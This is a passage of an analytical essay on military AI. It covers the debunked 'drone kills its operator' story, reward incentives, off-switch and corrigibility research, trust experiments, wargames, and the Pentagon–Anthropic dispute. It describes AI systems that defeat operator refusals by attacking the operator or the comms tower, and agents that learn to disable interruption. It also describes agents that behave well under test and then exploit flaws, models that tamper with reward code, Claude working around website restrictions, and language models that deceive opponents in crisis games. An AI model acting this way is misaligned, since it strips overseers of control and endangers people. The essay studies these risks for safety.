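The Royal Aeronautical Society held the conference on 23 and 24 May and published a summary of the talk. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the summary at length. In Hamilton's account, the Air Force was training an AI drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone got points for each site, but a human operator had the final say on strikes and sometimes refused them. The drone killed the operator, Hamilton said, because "that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then began deducting points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

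On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found no evidence for the original story and could not learn who had thought of it (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). PolitiFact rated the story false (Tuquero, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, 2023).

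Hamilton still maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the story described a "plausible outcome".

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who helped create Project Maven, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023) that the events could not have happened as Hamilton described, and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons would have caught anything like them. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on such weapons, told the same outlet that learning systems often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. More often, he said, they follow an instruction too literally or find a loophole in the scoring. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it never lost.

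Scharre's explanation makes the story less sinister without ruling it out. A drone could act against its operator without hostility if its score rose when the operator's refusals stopped, just as the Tetris program acted without any wish to cheat.

### Why a refusal costs points

Suppose a system earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator refuses 30 percent of the strikes it proposes. It earns an average of 7 points per proposed strike if it obeys the refusals and 10 if it ignores them. To remove the incentive to ignore refusals, a penalty must therefore average more than 3 points per proposed strike.

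Setting effective penalties is harder than it sounds. Suppose the system gains 300 points over a mission of 100 opportunities by ignoring the operator's 30 refusals. A penalty for each ignored refusal would have to exceed 10 points to cancel that gain. A single penalty for killing the operator would have to exceed the full 300, since a penalty of 200 would still leave the system 100 points ahead. A penalty of 1,000 would protect the operator but not the communications tower, because destroying the tower carries no penalty.

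The incentive also depends on what the weapon does when nobody answers. If it needs a "yes" for every strike, killing the operator cuts its score from 7 points per opportunity to zero. Killing the operator raises the score only if the weapon can strike without an answer, as it can when a person only supervises it and can stop it. Hamilton's drone supposedly needed a human "go", so the story doesn't quite work as told. The War Zone noticed this and asked whether the imaginary drone could rewrite its own rules. It also asked why attacking friendly forces only lost the drone points, when the designers could have blocked such attacks completely.

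A system could arrive at such an attack through trial and error or through planning. To learn it by trial and error, the drone must train in a simulation that includes the operator as something it can hit, and it must hit the operator at least once and then score better. A simulator built to teach a drone to recognise missile sites does not need to include the operator, which is a good reason to share Shanahan's doubts. If a planning program's model of the battle includes the operator's radio link and the effect of a refusal, a search for the highest-scoring plan can identify the link as a target without ever having attacked it.

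The training method also affects whether a program learns to disable its off switch. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learning methods in a tiny grid world, where a supervisor could stop the program from reaching its goal unless it first disabled the switch. Only two of the methods produced programs that learned to do so. With the other two, the program learned as if it always carried out the action it had chosen, so the interruptions did not influence what it learned.

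Designers can therefore choose a method that leaves the off switch alone, but a program that ignores its supervisor may also ignore other losses of control. In another test, the same two methods produced programs that walked into a bottle of whisky for a small reward, ignoring that it would make their later moves mostly random. A weapon trained in that way might fail to allow for damage to its own steering.

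A third test bears on Shanahan's confidence in the Pentagon's review. The supervisor first checked each program in a simulation, and stopped it in the real task if it had exploited a scoring flaw in the simulation. One method produced a program that behaved properly in the simulation and then exploited the flaw in the real task. This was a toy problem with three situations, so it gives little evidence of how often a weapon would do the same. But it shows that a test can reward a system for passing the test rather than for behaving properly in use. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes ways to judge whether military AI is ready for use, says complete assurance is "arguably impossible" in open-ended settings and suggests pass marks based on extensive testing.

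### Taking approval out of the score

Designers can keep the software from weighing approval against points by making approval a physical precondition for firing. However many points a strike would earn, the weapon cannot fire until the operator closes a circuit or sends a code that the software does not have. This is probably the best protection for a weapon that attacks one target at a time.

It has three weaknesses. The first is that approval needs a working link, and jamming is the main reason armies want weapons that work without one. An army can give approval before launch, but the operator then cannot refuse any target the weapon finds later.

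Second, the lock covers only what engineers connect it to. A lock on the bomb release does not stop the software from jamming a radar, attacking a computer network or passing a target to another unit.

The operator decides from what the software shows. If a system scores 10 points for each approved strike and none for a rejected one, raising the approval rate from 70 to 90 percent raises its average score from 7 points to 9. A system trained on that score could learn which descriptions of a target get approved. Those might be the ones that leave out a nearby hospital, even though the operator would still approve every strike carried out. To prevent this, designers can keep approvals out of the training score and give the operator a source of information that the software does not control.

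### A machine that gains from being corrected

Another approach is to change the objective so that a human's refusal helps the machine meet it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how this could work in a simple mathematical model. It started from the problem that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. As co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

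In the game, a robot is considering an action but is not certain of its value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and switching off is worth zero.

Suppose the action is a strike worth 10 if the commander would want it and −20 if not, perhaps because it would cut a hospital's power. The machine estimates that the commander would want 70 percent of such strikes. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 on average. If the machine waits for an operator who always judges correctly, only the wanted strikes go ahead, which is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 on average. The machine therefore gains 6 on average by letting the operator decide.

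In the earlier example, a refusal took away 10 points because every site counted as a success. Here, a refusal prevents a loss of 20. But real operators make mistakes, and the more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it takes to eliminate the benefit of waiting for approval. The last column of the table assumes that the operator is equally likely to misjudge good and bad strikes.

| Machine's estimate that the strike is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect operator | How often the operator must be right for waiting to be at least as good |
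|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | About 54% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | About 90% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Always |

The last row matches the paper's result that a machine certain of its objective has no incentive to wait for approval from an imperfect human. Sometimes people want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a weapon's certainty may be wrong, and software that is 95 percent sure and right 70 percent of the time would override an operator with better judgement.

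An operator who approves everything also removes the benefit of waiting. Waiting is then worth only as much as acting at once, or less if it takes time. This design therefore needs operators who really check targets. An officer who approves names after 20 seconds gives the machine very little reason to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a machine that is too uncertain about what people want is of little use to them. This loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from, so oversight is likely to make it less useful as decisions become more complex. Their model also assumes that the human is the machine's only source of information about the objective. If the machine has other sources, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning from them and then deciding.

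*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine does, and finds that a machine may do better by not waiting for approval, even when the human is perfectly rational. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of an operating system the computer runs. The assistant knows only which version the deletion code suits. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs code for the older version without asking, and asks only about code for the newer version, which could crash the computer, the average is 1.75.

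The assistant in this example shares the person's goal, so bypassing the person helps them on average. A commander might accept that for deleting files, but each air strike must be legally acceptable on its own, whatever the average result. The operator would also have much less information than the targeting software, which may draw on many more sensors and reports than a person can read. Garber and colleagues show that the machine can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed, but that passing on only part can make it defer less. An operator given ten seconds and a short summary would be receiving only part.

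Later work tries to avoid some of these assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of objectives is enough to make a machine accept correction in a version of Garber's game. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a hindrance to almost any goal, also discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for a machine that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such a machine would have no reason to resist shutdown, even if it were certain of its objective.

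These designs mostly address shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the task as building a machine that shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request. When a human refuses a strike, however, the machine keeps running and still has its goal. Thornley's machine might have no preference about how long it runs but still prefer a mission with 10 successful strikes to an equally long one with 7.

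### More routes to the same effect

If an operator refuses to approve a strike, an order to "hit this radar" ends there, but software ordered to "paralyse the network" still has many other ways to do it. If the software could attack ten parts of the network, and each plan includes one to three of them, there are 175 possible plans. An operator who rejected 30 percent of them would still leave more than 120.

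Suppose the operator refuses to let the software bomb a substation because it supplies a hospital. The software might then propose bombing a power line that feeds the substation, or shut the substation down with a cyberattack if the approval rule covers only bombs. Either action would cut the hospital's power without violating the refusal, because the operator objected to the harm but the system recorded only an objection to the target. This failure seems likelier than the software attacking its operator, because the system only has to keep following its original order. To prevent it, the operator would have to give a reason that the software could apply to every other plan, or approve the whole plan with its expected effects on civilians.

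Software also needs a way to measure the effect it is meant to produce, and it may improve the measurement without producing the effect. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that has to reduce the enemy's presence and judges its success by how much gunfire it detects. It begins to attack anything loud, including building sites and fireworks, which makes the area quieter but may leave the enemy in place.

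Radar silence is a similarly poor measure of whether an air defence network is down, since the crews may have switched off to wait for the aircraft, or the receiver that listens for the radars may have failed. The commander wants the aircraft to get through safely, but nobody can measure that until they are already in danger. Several independent measures would help, such as transmissions, images and intercepted orders, because it is harder to satisfy all of them by accident.

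AI researchers call this specification gaming, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as very common across many types of AI system. The paper cites an experiment in which language models were trained in settings where they could game their instructions in minor ways, such as by flattering users. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their reward. In a weapon, the operator's refusal may be part of what determines the score, so defeating the refusal could itself be a way of tampering with the score.

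Measuring more things cannot completely solve the problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a machine whose score covers only some of the things its designer cares about, and describes a complete list as impractical, if not impossible. The influence nets of 2001 had the same gap, because they counted harm to civilians only if someone entered it. The 2021 paper gives theoretical support for limiting a machine's side effects and for letting people keep correcting its objective as it works. Both would restrict an effects-seeking weapon, whose main attractions are a wide choice of actions and little need for human input.

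### What AI agents have done

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites, and that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

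This shows that a capable system can treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task without anyone rewarding it for attacking people. But Claude is a general-purpose model that can write programs and use many tools, while the software in most attack drones recognises objects and steers towards them. Such a drone has no way to work out that its operator is an obstacle. The restrictions also limited tools and data access, and a system that gets around a website fee might still obey a direct order from a person.

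The comparison is closer for software at headquarters, where a language model that plans attacks could search databases, send messages and assign targets to units, much as Claude uses tools on the internet. If an AI agent did the work that staff now do on Maven, its designers would need to keep the approval step on a system the agent could not change.

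## 2023–2026: Experiments on officers, the public and AI models

Even when software cannot bypass the approval step, the person approving can let bad targets through by trusting the machine too much, or ignore its good advice by trusting it too little. Researchers have tested how much ordinary adults, cadets and soldiers trust such machines. Others have compared AI planners with human staff, or put language models in charge of countries in a simulated crisis.

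### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft in pictures. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden. In most of the test rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

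People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after getting AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

The percentages do not quite establish this, because they count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A rate of 16 percent could mean that experts spotted bad advice or ignored good advice. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence. Among them, accuracy in using the AI's advice was higher for those with more background in AI, rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70.

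Most participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, while guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer, so these participants had less judgement of their own to give up than a trained analyst would.

### Cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

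In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

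The cadets also paid more attention to testing than the public did. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training, with little difference between human and AI advisers. The public made almost no distinction between tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and military decisions probably helped, but admit they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were much more common. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent. The gap in over-trust remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, so something else about the cadets mattered, though not necessarily their lessons. A fair way to test the training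 would be to give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets and compare them with the rest.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI about equally often, in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These figures may overstate distrust, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would have counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI disagreed with the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44 percent of them with AI advice, would have had about 520 such rounds, and the researchers count 516, nearly all of them.

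For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of a military targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led people to consider the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

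This is the best evidence so far against the belief that soldiers simply defer to machines. But officers who trust software less than people may still miss its mistakes. Suppose they approve 90 of 100 targets from human analysts and 80 of 100 from software. If 30 of the software's targets are bad, they still approve at least 10 bad ones. The explanations might help officers find errors, or they might only make bad targets more convincing.

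The result seems to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post, think those early reports were probably wrong. But the result and the accounts could both be true, because an officer may distrust a system and still approve its targets quickly when commanders have said to accept them. Kahn and colleagues warn that orders to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies could do harm even if no individual is biased.

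Senior American officers also say their trust in AI is conditional. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in an imaginary war with a powerful enemy. He varied nine features of the AI, such as its purpose, precision and degree of autonomy. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, more when a person kept some control, and more when international rules governed it. The survey measured stated trust, though, and officers who want human oversight may still be bad at providing it.

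### Machines that plan

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of AI planning tools in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Breaking Defense reports that in the first trial the tools helped staff make decisions seven times faster and produce three times as many valid solutions. In the second, people and software had to choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The third covered broader problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy ship.

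| Trial | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| Third | About 19 minutes, with 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's plans workable |

The figures for the second trial come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which quotes Major General Robert Claude's warning that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that a single algorithm change would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. The companies had only two weeks to write the software, so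 its mistakes are weak evidence of what a finished product could do.

The tools' speed also makes their output hard to review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review those for a single problem. In practice, the software would have to pick a few to show the officer, who would never see a good plan that the software ranked low.

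The third trial is the most impressive because the best tool was both better and faster than the human planners. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the results for both sides. However, the Air Force, which is developing these tools, did the scoring itself and compared the best of several tools with typical human planners.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the planners knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand, and some misremembered or forgot it under pressure, whereas Ohlund said a computer does not forget. The AI tools received the same material, but the company behind the best one had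 reworked all of it into a form its software could use.

The organisers also deliberately put the human planners under stress, so the result gives some support to the claim that a machine without emotions plans better under pressure. But the experiment had no calm group for comparison, and the planners struggled with unfamiliar problems and data. A team working with its usual systems might have done much better than 48 percent.

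None of these results measured an effect on an enemy. The Air Force judged whether a plan was "viable and tactically valid", meaning it could be carried out and made military sense. A plan to bomb four radars can meet that standard and still fail to shut down the network. Producing such plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how staff reach a decision they can carry out. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for real use.

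### Language models in a crisis

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. Each day, every country chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models, which are now long out of date, became more aggressive over time in at least some games, and it was hard to predict when. Arms races were common, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

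For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models reasoned well about each other's intentions and sometimes misled opponents by saying one thing and doing another. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks on cities were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the violence for a time. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a stated deadline.

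Better reasoning did not make these models peaceful. It is uncertain whether people would have escalated less, because no humans played Payne's game for comparison. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders face consequences that human and AI players in a game do not. The actions available and the rules for winning also affect how often players escalate.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same decisions in an imagined crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The people and the models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and on how the researchers had set up the game. The models also played much the same way whether they were told that the leaders were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", which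 suggests that they were poor at imitating different kinds of people.

These studies do not support the idea that a decision-maker without emotions will show more restraint. Arkin's argument was about a soldier who shoots too soon because he is afraid. In a nuclear crisis, fear often encourages restraint, since a leader who dreads the result has a strong reason to stop. However, the simulations do not isolate the effect of emotion, because language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about anger, pride and revenge, and can reproduce that behaviour without feeling anything.

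### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each from the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | AI supports decisions | A person stays in the loop | AI acts alone |
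|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identify possible targets for air strikes | Suggest ways to attack during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the system that destroys enemy units by itself lowest, but its average score was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. An average near the midpoint does not mean that most people were indifferent, since it can also result from strong disagreement. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller in China and Taiwan than in Europe.

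General opinions about AI predicted the answers best. People who thought AI would benefit society were much more likely to support its military uses. People who favoured a strong military were also more likely to support them, but the effect was smaller. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no effect on overall support for the six uses, but it lowered support for the system that kills without human intervention. The researchers were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. These people may have thought the technology was too dangerous for their country to go without.

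The survey called the least popular system a "defense system", which probably increased support for it. Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to matter more for an offensive weapon. The survey also took place a month before the war on Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, and it did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have seen the most of these weapons. It had no question about software that is given an effect and chooses its own targets. People who accept AI that identifies targets for a planned air strike might object if it also decided what the strike was for.

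### From the laboratory to combat

Experiments are good at finding what makes people trust a machine more or less, because researchers can change one thing and keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible in a war. When two groups of cadets see the same aircraft and get the same advice, and only the description of the adviser differs, that description must be the cause of any consistent difference in their answers.

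These experiments are much less useful for predicting how often officers will miss an error in combat. In the aircraft experiments, the AI's advice was wrong about half the time. Armies would not knowingly use a system that bad, but a better one may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Unlike a cadet who has done ten rounds, an officer who has checked 500 good targets in a row has learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

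Experiments that test one decision at a time also don't measure the effect of having more decisions to make. Shereshevsky considers this the more serious danger, though he says his argument is theoretical. The law does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and in the past they often could not find or strike them all. He compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 in a day. Even if officers checked every target properly, the software would make far more destruction possible.

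Planning trials have a different weakness, because somebody must decide in advance what makes a good plan. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the Italian army officer Gallitelli (2025) describes how often such judgements have failed in war. He cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that militaries consistently overestimate their weapons before using them in combat. He also quotes a 1988 publication for the US Congress, which concluded that a mathematical model of a war in Europe could not predict a real one, partly because nobody could put numbers on leadership, morale or tactical skill. The planners in Las Vegas relied on spreadsheets with each missile's chance of defeating its target, and those figures can become wrong if an enemy moves its radars or learns to jam the missile.

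The Air Force could make a trial more like combat by having a skilled opposing team run the air defences and change its methods as the trial went on. Scoring each plan by whether the aircraft got through would then test its effects against a closed system. A plan to make a government surrender cannot be tested this way, because officers playing a foreign cabinet do not risk losing their country, their power or their lives.

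## 2026: The dispute over rules in Washington and Geneva

In 2026, governments argued over how much to require officers to check a machine's targets. In Washington, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed whether a supplier may forbid the military to use its model in weapons that kill without human approval. In Geneva, diplomats tried to agree on international rules for such weapons.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

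American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but the terms always ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

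Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days. The memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also orders work on AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Such agents could help choose the effect, the targets and the weapons.

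In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the systems' reliability, but it had not accepted. He did not argue that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, and he supported partially autonomous ones like those in Ukraine. He also listed operational planning among the jobs Claude already did.

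His exception therefore covered only weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely". If Claude had proposed a list of targets and an officer had approved each in 20 seconds, a person would still have been in the loop.

The Pentagon's argument was about who decides how the military can use AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. A commander under missile attack should not have to wait for a software company to answer. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, puts the point well in arguing that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic's management is not accountable to voters in the way a president is.

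That is a good reason to keep companies out of decisions about particular strikes. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said he agreed, and that the two exceptions concerned broad kinds of use. The same point is a weaker reason to make a company sell its product for a job it thinks the product will do badly, especially as Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. "Any lawful use" restricts the military only as far as the law does. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a person to approve each strike.

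### From a contract dispute to a ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

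Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

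The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memorandum from Michael. The memorandum called Anthropic hostile and warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws about risky suppliers. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, which reached opposite results within a month.

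One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included Michael's email and the government's talks with Anthropic about using its newer Mythos model. Those talks made little sense if officials thought the company might sabotage its software. Lin also held that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, but she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

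The other law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges ruled on 25 September that the Pentagon could use this law to exclude Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their view that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

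Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion, because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it didn't cover a restriction that a company had openly written into its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law against sabotage. But the majority had a practical concern, because a commander can't easily know in advance which tasks a trained model will refuse.

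Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The appeal judges were more concerned with future models. The military will want new versions, and Anthropic trains its principles into each one, so a future Claude might refuse a task that the current one performs. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before use, which should catch some refusals. But in his January memorandum, Hegseth called for new models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing.

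The appeal judges and Lin also differed on how much weight to give one incident. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made the Pentagon doubt whether the software would keep working. The appeal judges took that doubt seriously. Lin noted that nothing in the record explained what had worried the executive, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation.

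The cases were about free speech, fair procedure and purchasing. Neither court decided whether a fully autonomous weapon is lawful or whether Claude could run one safely.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). A government lawyer told Lin's court that the Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September,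 according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Winning every appeal would clear Anthropic's name, but the Pentagon could still buy from other companies.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", including a ban on using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is looser, since it allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

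That clause forbids only what another rule already forbids, so the Pentagon could approve an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and argue that the clause did not apply.

OpenAI says the contract holds the military to today's rules even if the government later relaxes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this is probably wrong. The wording supports that conclusion, because it gives a date for the version of the directive that governs testing but none for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" in the promise about human control.

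OpenAI's technical safeguards may matter more. The company runs its models on cloud servers with its own filters, involves staff with security clearance, and does not put models on drones or other devices in the field. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which is true of a drone cut off by jamming. But software that chose targets for their effects would run mostly at headquarters, where a cloud connection is available, and could send its target list to drones with simpler software. OpenAI's filters and staff might notice this use, but keeping models off drones would not prevent it.

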